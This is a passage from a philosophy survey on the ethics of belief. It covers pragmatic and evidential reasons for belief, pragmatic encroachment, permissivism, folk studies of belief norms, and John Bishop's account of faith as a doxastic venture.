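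Her opponents are evidentialists, but not everyone who calls themselves an evidentialist opposes her. *Varieties of Evidentialism* (Thomas Kelly, 2025) distinguishes evidentialism as an account of epistemic justification from evidentialism as anti-pragmatism. The first concerns what makes a belief justified as an attempt to get at the truth. A person could accept it and still think practical reasons sometimes outweigh epistemic ones.

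Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, who gave evidentialism its best-known modern statement in 1985, discuss the case of Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is unfaithful. It would be best for her to stay married, but she could not do so if she believed he was cheating. They say that she epistemically ought to believe he is unfaithful but practically ought not to. Feldman later added that there is no further question of what she should believe full stop, since "should" always needs a standard. Elizabeth Jackson, in *Permissivist Evidentialism* (2026), objects that this is useless to anyone who wants advice. Rinard, by contrast, would advise Sally to have whichever belief would be best for her.

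Nishi Shah argues in *A New Argument for Evidentialism* (2006) that Sally could not take this advice in the way that people take reasons. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A reason to believe something must be a consideration from which a person could reason her way to believing it.
2. When a person asks herself whether to believe a claim, that question gives way to the question whether the claim is true.
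3. Only evidence bears on whether it is true.
4. So only evidence can be a reason to believe.

The second step, which philosophers call transparency, is hard to deny. Sally can hardly reason, "He is probably cheating, but I would be happier if he weren't, so he isn't." Wishes do influence what people believe, but usually without the believer noticing.

In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard replies that a pragmatist can grant that nobody believes without evidence. Evidence might help cause a belief without being the person's reason for holding it. Having money in her pocket enables a woman to buy flowers, but she buys them because it is her mother's birthday. Similarly, some evidence of her husband's good character might enable Sally to trust him, while her reason for trusting him is the marriage. This could be true of Sally, though she might find it disturbing to accept.

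The first step seems more doubtful. Someone with an early flight has a reason to be asleep by midnight, but dwelling on that reason tends to keep them awake. Shah can answer that people often form beliefs by reasoning but do not fall asleep that way. The pragmatist can then reply that Shah has described only the reasons that lead someone into a state by reflection, and that there are also reasons to be in a state.

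In *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), Kelly challenges the pragmatist instead. He considers someone who does not want to know how a film ends because she is about to see it, but a stranger tells her. She now has excellent reason to believe the stranger, although the belief serves none of her goals and spoils the film for her. A pragmatist has to say either that she has no reason to believe the stranger, which is odd, or that her reason is not a practical one. The second answer is better, but it brings back the distinctively epistemic reasons that Rinard hoped to do without.

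### A bribe to believe

Suppose a billionaire offers a woman a million pounds to believe that the number of stars is even. She has no evidence either way. If a safe pill could produce the belief, the money would give her good reason to take it.

Evidentialists say that the money is nevertheless the *wrong kind of reason* for believing. It is a reason to want the belief, or to bring it about, but it has nothing to do with whether the number of stars is even. The standard for belief is truth, and other attitudes seem to have their own standards, such as merit for admiration. A bribe to admire a dull poet gives one a reason to wish one admired him, but it doesn't make him any more admirable.

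A pragmatist can reply that people do not usually draw this distinction. If the billionaire pays the woman to be in Edinburgh at noon, nobody would say that she has a reason to travel there but no reason to be there. Stephanie Leary makes the related point in *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief* (2017) that citing truth as the standard of correctness for belief does not settle whether practical reasons can justify a belief. A parent who plays chess with a small child may have good reason to make a bad move. The move is still bad by the standards of chess, but those standards do not determine what the parent has reason to do.

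Both sides would tell the woman to take the pill, and both think she will then believe something for which she has no evidence. There is still a practical case for assessing her belief separately from its benefits, because people rely on one another's beliefs for information. A passenger who hears that the shipowner believes his ship is sound will assume he has grounds for this. If the owner believes it because someone paid him to, the passenger has learned nothing about the ship. Rinard may be right that the bribed woman should have the belief, all things considered, but other people need to know that she has no evidence for it.

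### When high stakes demand more evidence

On another view, called pragmatic encroachment, practical considerations affect how much evidence a person needs without being reasons for or against a belief. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) illustrates it with an example. Hannah and Sarah drive to the bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on the deposit, she seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. But if a large bill is due, their account is nearly empty, and Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours, Hannah seems not to know that it will be open, although she remembers the same things.

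Suppose queueing is a loss of 1, and Hannah's credence that the bank will open tomorrow is 0.95. If finding it closed would be a loss of 5, waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so she should drive home. If finding it closed would be a loss of 1,000, waiting has an expected loss of 50, so she should join the queue. So far, this is the same calculation as in the umbrella case. In *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009), Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath connect action to knowledge by arguing that if a person knows something, she knows it well enough to act on it. On this view, when the bill is due, Hannah does not know that the bank will be open, because she should not act on that claim. If she does know it in the low-stakes version, then knowledge depends on more than evidence. Some defenders of this view say the same of justified belief.

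This seems to imply, strangely, that if the creditor calls to cancel the bill, Hannah comes to know that the bank opens on Saturdays without learning anything about the bank.

Jackson offers another explanation in *How Belief-Credence Dualism Explains away Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019). Hannah can keep believing that the bank will be open, but when so much depends on it, she should rely on her credence of 0.95 instead of her belief. The same is true of the parent at the frozen lake, who trusts the ice but keeps the children off it. A defender of encroachment would have to say that the parent loses her knowledge, or even her justified belief, when the children run towards the ice.

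The reluctance to say that Hannah knows may also have a psychological explanation. Ichikawa (2018), in *Faith and Epistemology*, describes someone who has thoroughly investigated a prospective business partner and has enough evidence to go ahead. She is still likely to feel unsure, because the stakes are so high. Similarly, a visitor steps onto the glass Skywalk over the Grand Canyon and panics, though he knows that it is safe. If high stakes make people feel uncertain even when their evidence is sufficient, the feeling that Hannah doesn't know is weak support for encroachment. The principle that people may act on what they know is better support, and Jackson has to reject or qualify it.

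Even if pragmatic encroachment is true, it does little to support Pascal's argument. On the usual versions, a belief needs more evidence when acting on it would do more harm if it were false, but rewards for believing, whether from God or a billionaire, do not reduce the evidence needed.

### When the evidence leaves a choice

Permissivism would give practical reasons a larger role in justifying belief. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude towards a claim, while their opponents say it allows at most one. Many evidentialists side with the opponents, but Jackson argues that evidentialists can be permissivists. On her view, evidence alone determines which attitudes are epistemically rational, and it occasionally allows two or three.

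Jackson's main example is a murder trial. An eyewitness incriminates Steven, there were bone fragments in his yard, and his DNA was in the victim's car. Framing him this way would have taken great care. But the police have a motive to frame him, someone may have manipulated the witness, and a serial killer whose usual victims resemble this one was nearby. Jackson thinks a juror could rationally believe that Steven is guilty, believe that he is not, or withhold judgement.

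She suggests that when the evidence supports several attitudes equally well, and a non-epistemic norm, such as a practical or moral one, requires one of them, a person should adopt that one. Suppose Sally's evidence permits her either to believe that her husband is cheating or to withhold judgement. She can then withhold judgement for the sake of the marriage without going against her evidence. Similarly, if the evidence permits but does not require someone to assume that a woman in an office is an administrative assistant, they should withhold judgement on moral grounds.

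This is a more modest use of practical reasons than Rinard's, and it makes transparency less of a problem. When Sally asks whether her husband is faithful, she can appeal to evidence on both sides. But the good of her marriage doesn't help answer that question, so it remains unclear how she could knowingly settle on an attitude for the sake of her marriage.

Feldman objects that people should withhold judgement when evidence is complicated or ambiguous. Jackson replies that they would then have to withhold on most controversial questions in religion, ethics and politics. An evidentialist could accept this consequence, since holding many opinions does little to show that people are entitled to them. Jackson's better reply uses the example of an eye chart, on which a patient can read every letter near the top and none near the bottom. Somewhere in between, his evidence supports believing that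 a letter is a D exactly as well as it supports withholding judgement, so telling him to withhold would favour one of two equally good responses.

But a case like this is a narrow basis for a general permission. Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, concedes that perfectly balanced cases are probably rare and that a little more evidence resolves them. She therefore relies more on cases like the trial, where the evidence is hard to add up because it is of such different kinds. One of her examples is a startup with a strong team and experienced backers, but also a crowded market, doubtful growth figures and advisers who disagree.

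Permissivists need to explain how these cases differ from a coin toss, where everyone agrees that one should withhold judgement. One difference is the effect of small changes. If a fair coin becomes slightly biased towards heads, heads is the better bet. But someone torn between careers in law and music may stay torn when the law firm adds £500 to its offer, which suggests that the careers were not exactly equal. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026) adapts this "small improvement" argument to the virtues of theories, to show that a single person may have more than one rational option. The juror's evidence could be similar, in that one more shaky witness need not settle what she should believe.

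However, suppose the juror's evidence requires a credence of 0.6 that Steven is guilty. If she believes him innocent, she believes something she thinks only 0.4 likely, which is irrational if rational belief requires a credence of at least one half. So a defender of all three options has to say either that the evidence also leaves her credence open, or that she can rationally believe something she thinks less likely than not.

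A choice between believing and withholding requires neither claim. As in James's argument from two aims, the juror's threshold depends on how much she minds error. With a credence of 0.8, she may believe that Steven is guilty if her threshold is 0.75, but should withhold judgement if it is 0.9. Jackson describes a proposal by Zach Quanbeck and Alex Worsnip on which a person may sometimes choose her attitude to error and her belief together. Jackson asks when such a change is allowed. The answer matters because a person who can reset her threshold for every claim can set it low for the claims she likes.

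Suppose the shipowner's evidence had permitted him either to believe that the ship was sound or to withhold judgement. Concern for the emigrants would have favoured withholding judgement, while the cost of an overhaul would have favoured believing. Jackson acknowledges that her principle does not decide between moral and practical considerations when they conflict. The principle needs a further rule giving priority to the people at risk before a shipowner should use it.

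Some conflicts with the evidence would remain even then. Jackson imagines a mafia that will kill a man's family unless he believes that 1 + 1 = 3. No sensible permissivist thinks his evidence allows that belief. How many others remain depends on how often evidence leaves a choice, and Scott Stapleford and Jackson disagree about this in *Must Beliefs and Evidence Agree?* (2026). They agree that evidence has priority, but Stapleford holds that *any* mismatch between belief and evidence is an error the believer should correct.

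### What people think others ought to believe

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems obvious about cases like Sally's. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested what seems obvious to other people. In their first study, 839 adults recruited online in the United States each read one of six stories in which the evidence pointed one way and a moral consideration pointed the other. In one story, Adam learns that the police have found cocaine in an old friend's room. The friend begs Adam to believe he is innocent, but more bad news follows.

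Participants estimated what chance of innocence a perfectly detached artificial intelligence with all of Adam's information would assign. They also gave the range of estimates consistent with the evidence, and then said what Adam *ought* to believe. The table shows the average answers, as percentages, and the share of participants who recommended a belief more hopeful than any estimate in their own range.

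| Hopeful belief | Most accurate | Ought to believe | Recommended going outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marriage will last | 49 | 68 | 33% |
| The husband will survive cancer | 24 | 36 | 23% |
| The approaching Black man is not dangerous | 30 | 39 | 14% |
| The pupil will behave | 17 | 25 | 13% |
| The friend is innocent | 39 | 44 | 9% |
| The woman is a surgeon, not a nurse | 30 | 31 | 8% |

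Overall, 53% of participants recommended a more hopeful belief than the one they had called most accurate. The difference was significant in every story except the one about the surgeon. Some of these participants may have thought, as James did, that confidence in an outcome helps bring it about. That could apply to the marriage, but not to the friend, because a hopeful belief couldn't change whether the friend had the cocaine.

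The second study, with 1,021 participants, compared pairs of people who had the same information. In one story the pair was Adam and Jasmine, and Jasmine had drifted away from the friend. When both characters believed the hopeful claim, Adam out of loyalty and Jasmine because she preferred to, participants rated the loyal believer's belief as more justified and permissible (5.02 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). They also rated the loyal believer's evidence as more adequate (3.87 against 3.37), although it was the same evidence. That is roughly what one would expect if people thought that a kind belief needs less evidence when it is held out of loyalty. The pattern held in three of the four stories, but not in the one about the pupil. Evidence still mattered to participants, who on average across the stories rated beliefs that fitted it as more justified than hopeful ones (5.17 against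 4.68).

These results challenge evidentialists who claim that everyone finds practical reasons for belief absurd, but they do not show that evidentialists are wrong about what people should believe. Cusimano told PsyPost, in *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, that the studies show only that people think it would be right to base beliefs on practical reasons, not that they actually do so. People can also be wrong about norms of reasoning. If most people thought that a coin was due to land tails after five heads, that would not be a reason to revise probability theory.

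The word "ought" adds another problem, because a participant who says that Adam ought to think his friend innocent may mean that this would be the loyal thing to believe. Feldman and Conee can agree with her, since they allow that a belief may be morally best but epistemically unjustified. Rinard can agree too, and would add that there is no separate epistemic question, so the participants' answers fit either view.

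## When is a doxastic venture permissible?

Pascal's unbeliever and the woman with the billionaire's pill both want to acquire a belief, whereas John Bishop writes about people who already have one and must decide whether to rely on it. *Non-evidential believing and permissivism about evidence* (Cockayne, Efird and colleagues, 2015) describes someone in this position, here called Ruth. She grows up in a community where everyone believes in God, and she goes to church, prays and helps at a homeless shelter because she thinks God wants her to. At school she finds Thomas Aquinas's arguments for God's existence fairly good. At university she meets people who think they are bad, and realises that she would not have believed in God if she had grown up among atheists. She goes back over the evidence, trying to see it from both sides, and concludes that it leaves the question open, but it still seems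 to her that God exists.

If Ruth keeps living by her belief, she makes a doxastic venture. Bishop argued in 2002 that such ventures are sometimes permissible. He developed the argument in *Believing by Faith* (2007) and restated it in 2022.

### Venturing without believing at will

Ruth did not choose her belief, and she can't drop it at will. Bishop accepts this, but thinks believing has an active side as well as a passive one. To *hold* a claim true is to have the attitude that it is true, which is not under a person's direct control. *Taking* it to be true is an action, that of using the claim as a premise in deciding what to do. In an example from Bishop's book, Mary shows her pet tortoise to guests at tea on the lawn. She holds it true that the tortoise can hide surprisingly quickly, and she takes this to be true in deciding to keep an eye on it.

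Mary moves from holding a belief to be true to taking it to be true in her reasoning without noticing, but people can stop themselves from making that move. Someone who discovers that one of his beliefs comes from prejudice can refuse to act on it, even if it still feels true. Ruth could do the same with her belief in God. If she lets it guide her instead, she acts voluntarily, without willing herself to believe anything. Griffioen (2014) explains in *(Ad-)ventures in faith* that Bishop also requires her to give the belief its full weight, so someone who uses a belief only tentatively in her reasoning is not making a fully doxastic venture.

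Ruth's belief also has to survive her discovery that the evidence doesn't support it. Bishop thinks it can, because it has passional causes, which for him include belonging to a culture or a religious tradition. He grants that people usually become less inclined to believe something when they notice they lack evidence for it, and that this is part of thinking well, but he denies that it always happens.

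Eklund (2014), in *Is non-evidential believing possible?*, thinks that nobody can consciously keep such a belief. Suppose Ruth reflects on hers and sees that her upbringing doesn't indicate that God exists, and that her evidence is inconclusive. She now believes in God regardless of what seems true to her. Eklund argues that once she realises this, she can no longer believe in God, because to believe something is to regard it as true.

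Bishop had already written in the book that believing a claim means believing it *true*, not necessarily *evident*. Ruth can therefore admit that her evidence does not show that God exists while it still seems to her that he does. Cockayne and colleagues defend Bishop by appealing to permissivism. Ruth's upbringing gave her standards for weighing evidence as well as her belief in God, and by those standards it still seems true to her that God exists. She can recognise that other people's standards are equally reasonable and continue to judge by her own.

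This defence justifies the belief but makes it less of a venture. If Ruth's standards are reasonable and her evidence supports God's existence by those standards, she is in one sense following her evidence, like Jackson's juror.

Bishop does better to rely on his own distinction, though Eklund could object by comparing Ruth's case to an optical illusion. Two lines may still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but she no longer believes that they are. Perhaps Ruth, too, has only a lingering impression, not a belief. But the measurement is evidence against the impression that the lines are unequal, whereas Ruth thinks her evidence is balanced. Many religious people describe themselves as Ruth would, and it would be surprising if none of them believed in God.

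### Bishop's conditions

Bishop's first condition for a permissible venture is that evidence cannot settle the question, even in principle. The shipowner, who could have ordered a survey, doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the woman with the secret, who could have asked about her friend. Most couples about to marry don't meet it either, because what they know about each other makes it more or less likely that the marriage will last, even though they can't be certain. Bishop also never permits anyone to believe *against* the evidence.

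Bishop's permission therefore covers much less than the phrase "beyond the evidence" suggests. In 2022, he applied it mainly to whole worldviews. He thinks Christianity, Marxist dialectical materialism, and the view that reality contains nothing beyond what a completed natural science could describe all require a venture.

The question must also be what James called a genuine option. It is one for Ruth because both answers appeal to her, her whole way of life depends on which she accepts, and what matters to her is whether or not she believes. A philosopher who wonders idly whether numbers exist can leave the question open.

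Bishop adds to James's account the requirement that the motive for the venture be morally admirable, or at least not morally flawed. He thinks that being moved by the Christian Gospel is a good enough motive, but that merely wishing a claim to be true is not. He doesn't say how to tell good motives from bad ones in general, and assumes that someone can supply a theory of this.

Bishop added the condition on motives partly to deal with belief in a white-supremacist God, which James's own conditions might permit. If the motive is contempt for other races, Bishop's condition rules out the belief. In the main text of the 2002 paper, Bishop says that a condition on motives also rules out immoral *content*, but a man might believe in the racist God out of love for the grandfather who brought him up, and his motive is not obviously worse than Ruth's. In a footnote, Bishop credits the philosopher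 Rae Langton with the point that if someone can have an admirable motive for an objectionable belief, the account must also require that the content itself conform to correct morality. The book includes both conditions.

The condition on content rules out the grandson's venture, but only by relying on the independent judgement that racism is wrong. It won't help him discover his mistake because, as Bishop admits, a person can apply the condition only by the moral values she *takes* to be correct, and the grandson may think his values are correct. Bad people can misapply any moral principle, so this is hardly a special objection to Bishop's. Still, the condition is better as a standard for judging ventures than as a safeguard against bad ones.

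It also restricts some respectable believers. Suppose Ruth's moral views imply that nothing could justify a perfectly good and all-powerful God in allowing the world's suffering. On Bishop's account, she is then not permitted to have faith in such a God, however admirable her motives.

### Epistemic integrity

Rinard would let Ruth believe whatever has the best consequences, but Bishop would not, as his later work makes especially clear. He argues that a commitment to a worldview is *morally* permissible only if it is also *epistemically* permissible, meaning that the person uses her rational capacities properly in trying to gain truth and avoid error. He calls this epistemic integrity. Her motive must include a concern to live in line with how things really are, so she may not commit herself solely because she wants to conform or because the claim is pleasant. The claim she commits to must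 also be consistent with the known facts.

Bishop uses Pascal's Wager to explain why truth matters. If there is no afterlife, someone who puts all her hope in one may miss the only fulfilment available to her. This gives a bettor good reason to care which worldview is true, but a decision theorist could include that loss in Pascal's table of outcomes. Bishop's requirement is better supported by his other thought, that there is something morally wrong with a person who decides how to live without caring whether she is right.

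The requirement also helps with a problem that Griffioen raises for the book. She imagines Hildy, who grows up as a Mennonite, studies philosophy, and concludes that the evidence points markedly against God's existence. Yet Hildy still feels that God exists, and she realises that Bishop would allow her to go on believing in good conscience if she thought the evidence was undecidable. So she reads authors who agree with him, takes notes only on the arguments she likes, goes to conferences of anti-evidentialists, and picks a sympathetic thesis adviser. Eventually she is convinced that the evidence is undecidable. Griffioen thinks it odd to say that Hildy is now entitled to her belief in God, even if she is right about the evidence.

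The requirement of epistemic integrity rules Hildy out if it applies to how she assessed the evidence as well as to how she came to believe in God. Bishop should apply it to both. Otherwise anyone who wants to believe something can persuade herself that the evidence will never settle it, and then believe it anyway. But applying the requirement to both means that a venturer must first inquire fairly, so Bishop has to accept something close to Clifford's duty of inquiry.

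Griffioen also thinks the book's account excludes too many people. It requires a venturer to recognise that her evidence doesn't settle the question. Many believers have never considered whether it does. Griffioen's example is Abraham, who was not an epistemologist. Some theologians think they can prove God's existence, and some philosophers think belief in God needs no proof. It seems unfair to say that none of these people has faith.

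Bishop's 2022 paper avoids this result by dropping the requirement. A person's commitment may go beyond the evidence without her noticing, just as a walker may take a risk by crossing a rotten bridge that she thinks is sound. Abraham then counts as making a venture again. But a theologian who relies on a bad proof doesn't knowingly venture anything, and whether we should criticise him seems to depend on whether it was reasonable to trust the proof.

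McKaughan and Howard-Snyder (2023), in *Theorizing about Christian faith in God with John Bishop*, ask why faith should require going beyond the evidence. They imagine Jane, who lives in a world where everyone has been as directly aware of God as of other people for tens of thousands of generations, and where she and her neighbours compare their experiences and find that they agree. On Bishop's definition, Jane's evidence may be too good for her to have Christian faith. Yet people can trust a friend while having excellent evidence that he is trustworthy. This is a fair objection to Bishop's use of the word "faith", but it does not affect his account of when ventures are permissible, since Jane doesn't need to make one.

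Bishop also considers whether Ruth's belief might be a good one to hold for reasons she can't see. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that if God exists, he has probably given people a faculty for recognising him. Ruth's belief could then come from a reliable source even though she has no proof. But she can conclude from this only that her belief is probably in good order *if* God exists. Bishop points out that a Muslim could say the same about Islam, so Ruth can't use the argument to reassure herself that she is right to rely on her belief in Christianity, and she still has to venture.

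Bishop expects his debate with evidentialists to end in a similar impasse, and recommends choosing the view that best fits our considered moral judgements about how to live. Clifford would gladly accept this test, since he begins with a moral judgement about a shipowner. But Bishop condemns the shipowner too, so that case doesn't decide between them. They disagree about people like Ruth, and a clear moral judgement in Clifford's favour is harder to find there, at least while her religion leads her to a homeless shelter.

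### Can't Ruth just use a credence?

Ruth may not need to choose between relying on her belief and abandoning it. She could estimate how likely it is that God exists and act on that estimate, as the man with the umbrella did with the rain. Bishop calls this the decision-theoretic objection. If a person can always base her actions on a credence, she has guidance even when the evidence is inconclusive, and she never needs passional causes to settle what to do.

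Bishop first answers that no particular credence fits the evidence on a question that evidence cannot settle. To choose 0.4, Ruth would have to estimate how far the evidence supports God's existence, and she has concluded that it can't decide the matter. But he acknowledges that credences can be vague. Suppose Ruth's ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and that a secular life has a value of 0, while a religious life has a value of 10 if God exists and −1 if he doesn't. With a credence of *p*, the expected utility of a religious life is 10*p* − (1 − *p*), which rises from 1.2 to 7.8 across that range. Since this is always above 0, she should choose the religious life, and she doesn't have to believe in God to do so.

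Sometimes a vague credence gives no such guidance. If the religious life has a value of −10 when God doesn't exist, its expected utility ranges from −6 to 6. Even with the original values, she gets no guidance if the evidence is so unhelpful that her credence ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. Decision theorists have proposed rules for these cases, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but she can't use evidence about God to decide which rule to adopt. So a credence doesn't always determine what to do.

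This helps Bishop only a little. Ruth's upbringing might now tip the balance towards a religious life, but she could live that life while remaining unsure whether God exists. Richard Swinburne holds that reasonable faith requires only acting on the assumption that God exists, and Buckareff also thinks that faith is a venture without belief. Bishop has to find questions on which it matters whether a person *believes*, not just how she acts.

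### Framework principles

Bishop looks for these questions among framework principles. A framework principle is a claim that a whole system of belief and practice presupposes, and that people cannot test from inside that system. He takes an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Physicists used Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration to make predictions in an enormous number of experiments, but did not treat the results as tests of the law. If a prediction failed, they could look for a force they had missed. The claim that God exists and is trustworthy plays a similar part for religious believers, who assume it rather than test it when they wonder what to pray for.

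People can test some framework principles from outside the framework. For example, physicists used a different theory to find that Newton's law holds only approximately. But it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim that there is an external world, since any observation offered as evidence already presupposes it. Nobody can seriously avoid accepting that claim, so accepting it is not much of a venture. Bishop needs a framework that people can accept or reject, but whose principles they can't support or undermine without arguing in a circle.

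Bishop thinks that belief in God may be a framework of this kind. Suppose Ruth prays for her sick mother, who recovers. Ruth can count this as an answer to her prayer only if she already assumes that there is a God who answers prayers. Bishop admits that showing that *all* the evidence is like this would take an extended argument, and cites William Alston's argument that we cannot show any of our basic ways of forming beliefs to be reliable without circularity. In the book, Bishop compares the evidence about God to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, and points out that equally intelligent and well-informed people have disagreed about it for centuries. But long disagreement is weak evidence that a question is undecidable in principle, since people also disagreed for centuries about whether the earth moves.

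Suppose he is right about the circularity. This would explain why no credence fits the evidence, and why Ruth can't put off the question, since not accepting the framework means living outside it. It would not yet explain why she should believe that God exists rather than merely assume it. Bishop gives two reasons for thinking that believing would be no less reasonable:

1. Where the evidence favours no particular credence, a person who assumes that God exists may reasonably do so with any degree of confidence that isn't negligible. So she may do so with a confidence close to 1, which is near enough to belief.
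2. Evidence cannot motivate her even to *assume* that God exists. She needs a passional motive for that as well, so the fact that belief has a passional motive does not make it any less reasonable.

If believing and assuming are equally reasonable, Bishop prefers believing, because Christian faith seems to involve an assurance that a mere assumption lacks.

This is the weakest part of his reply. Even if no credence fits the evidence better than the others, they may not all be reasonable. If someone handed Ruth a coin with an unknown bias, she would have no basis for an exact credence in heads, but it would be strange for her to be almost certain of heads. Her confidence also affects what she does. Suppose some sacrifice has a value of 1 if God exists and −10 if he doesn't. Its expected utility is *p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is negative for every credence between 0.2 and 0.8. With a credence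 of 0.99 it is 0.89, so she should make the sacrifice. Bishop could reply that someone who merely assumes that God exists, and gives the assumption full weight, would also make the sacrifice. But that person seems just as rash. Ruth could instead adopt the assumption for some purposes, such as prayer, and not for others.

The appeal to motives is no more convincing. Wanting something is a respectable motive for action. A man may search for his missing brother because he longs to find him alive, but the same longing seems a poor motive for believing that his brother is alive. So even if Ruth needs a passional motive both for assuming and for believing, the motive may be a good one only for assuming. Bishop could answer that a religious upbringing is not like a wish, because a tradition may contain some truth. But Ruth would need a reason to think that hers does, and on Bishop's account she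 can't get one without arguing in a circle.

### Could anything settle the question?

In *John Bishop's leaps of faith*, Beach (2013) argues that a venture is impossible when a question is undecidable. A venture has an outcome, but transcendent religious claims can't have one because nothing can settle them. Beach draws on logical positivism, a movement that dismissed claims as meaningless if no experience could verify them, and concludes that religious belief is logically equivalent to agnosticism.

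The woman who told her friend a secret took a risk even if she never finds out whether the friend kept it, because the friend either talked or didn't. Bishop assumes, against the positivists, that God's existence can likewise be a matter of fact even if nobody can check it. He also says that a person with faith can admit that the public evidence doesn't require belief, but can't suspend judgement in practice. Ruth organises her life around God, unlike an agnostic who suspends judgement in practice. Beach is right, though, that being undecidable is a disadvantage in a venture. A friend may prove trustworthy in time, but Bishop accepts that Christians may have to keep renewing their commitment without any such confirmation, and Ruth may never find out if she is wrong.

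McKaughan and Howard-Snyder think that evidence *could* settle whether Christianity is true. If Jesus had never existed, people who spent their whole lives in the small village of Nazareth would have known it, even though their evidence is now lost. Or suppose that the stars rearranged themselves one night to spell out a message from God confirming Christianity, and on the following nights displayed the books of the New Testament. If such evidence is possible, Christianity fails Bishop's condition that evidence cannot settle the question in principle. His account would then imply that Christian faith is never permissible, which is almost as sweeping as Clifford's rule. (They warn that Bishop may not accept their reading of him.)

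In his book, Bishop concedes part of this. Proof that Jesus was a myth would, he allows, refute orthodox Christianity, though not belief in God or some revisionary forms of Christianity. He could respond to the example of the stars by repeating his view that nobody can interpret an experience as a divine message without going beyond what the evidence can settle. But after a week of scripture in the night sky, it would be stubborn to insist that the evidence was still balanced. The message might come from a capricious pantheon or from whoever runs a computer simulation, but historians and scientists accept many claims that have conceivable alternatives.

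The example causes a further difficulty for Bishop. If seeing the message would raise Ruth's credence in Christianity, then by the rule for updating, not seeing it should lower her credence, if only very slightly. So an ordinary night sky is also evidence, which makes it less clear that her evidence supports no credence at all.

Bishop could require only that evidence cannot settle the question for people in Ruth's position. But a couple cannot settle before their wedding whether their marriage will last, so he would have to explain why they are not also permitted to believe beyond their evidence. He could sensibly reply that their evidence supports a credence, perhaps 0.7, while Ruth's supports none. But his permission would then depend on that claim about Ruth's evidence, which the night sky puts in doubt.

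McKaughan and Howard-Snyder suggest a way out that does not depend on it. By 2022, Bishop allowed that a person may commit herself to Christianity without believing it, for instance because she thinks it would be very good if true. He also used L. Jonathan Cohen's notion of acceptance, which lets someone accept a claim while giving it a low probability. Ruth could then live as a Christian while keeping whatever credence her evidence supports, and an evidentialist would not object to what she believes.

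## Can one commit to a claim without believing it?

Several philosophers think a commitment like Ruth's never requires belief. They rely on the distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman developed for other subjects, such as juries, scientific theories and everyday planning.

### Acceptance

Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, distinguishes belief, a feeling that a person passively finds she has, from acceptance, a policy she decides to adopt. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another.

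Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who believes that her client is guilty. For professional reasons, the lawyer accepts that he is innocent while she tries the case, but she need not accept it at brunch with her friends. She could hardly *believe* that he is innocent only while she is in court.

Acceptance also helps people plan. Suppose a man wants to extend his house and has £110,000. Builders' estimates range from £80,000 to £120,000, and he thinks £100,000 is most likely. He plans on £120,000 and does the work in two stages, because running out of money with the roof off would be much worse than having some left over. If a friend offered him a bet on the final cost, he would still name £100,000.

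Weighing every possible cost by its probability each time he made a decision would take him a long time, and his wife and his bank need a single figure to work with. Bratman thinks people rely on plans because their time and attention are limited and they have to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. So the man has a reason to stop considering the lower estimates, but the man with the umbrella had no such reason to ignore the rain.

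### Faith as acceptance

Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, asks for more than Swinburne, who requires only that a person act on an assumption. Alston imagines the captain of a defensive team in American football, who thinks that his opponents will probably run the ball up the middle and lines up his players to stop it. The captain might use this only as a working hypothesis. If he accepts it, Alston says, he regards it as true, though without the feeling that it is true that comes with belief. What he knows of the other side limits what he can accept, so he could not accept that their quarterback will run the wrong way.

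On this definition the lawyer doesn't accept her client's innocence, since she doesn't regard it as true. Alston wants the stronger notion because he denies that Christians who accept their doctrines without firmly believing them are engaged in make-believe. But it is hard to say what regarding a claim as true adds. Without the feeling, only a readiness to reason from the claim, act on it and defend it seems to remain, and the lawyer does all of that in court. Jackson, in *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, objects that acceptance is something people do because of their beliefs and desires, not a further state of mind. Perhaps the captain differs from the lawyer only in thinking the evidence favours his claim.

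Buckareff argues in *Can faith be a doxastic venture?* that Bishop has not shown that faith beyond the evidence has to involve belief, or even that it can. Bishop's own distinction between holding a claim true and taking it to be true supports Buckareff's argument, because someone who had never believed in God could still take his existence for granted in deciding how to live, and would run the same risk as Ruth. Bishop defends full belief by appealing to the assurance it brings, but a commitment made without that assurance is just as much a venture, though a less comfortable one.

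The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of complete reliance without belief. Thomas, who grew up with a deep distrust of the police, is stuck in a dangerous spot, and an officer is waiting below to catch him. The officer has given Thomas good evidence that he is reliable, but Thomas can't overcome his distrust. He jumps anyway, and because a jump can't be partial, he relies on the officer completely. Thomas goes beyond what he believes but not beyond his evidence, which supports relying on the officer.

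### Reliance that lasts

A father who dresses up as Santa Claus on Christmas Eve goes along with the claim that he is Santa, but he has no faith that he is. Howard-Snyder and McKaughan (2022), in *Theorizing about faith with Lara Buchak*, use this case against Buchak's early account, and offer a theory of their own. On their theory, a person has faith that a claim is true when:

- she cares about its being true, and is at least partly in favour of it;
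- she has a "positive cognitive attitude" towards it; and
- as a result, she is disposed to rely on its being true, and to keep doing so when this becomes difficult.

The condition about caring excludes someone who believes that pirates will carry out their threat to kill him, but it allows mixed feelings. A revolutionary on his way to the guillotine doesn't want to die, but he can have faith that the blade will kill him quickly, because he prefers that to a slow death from a blunt blade.

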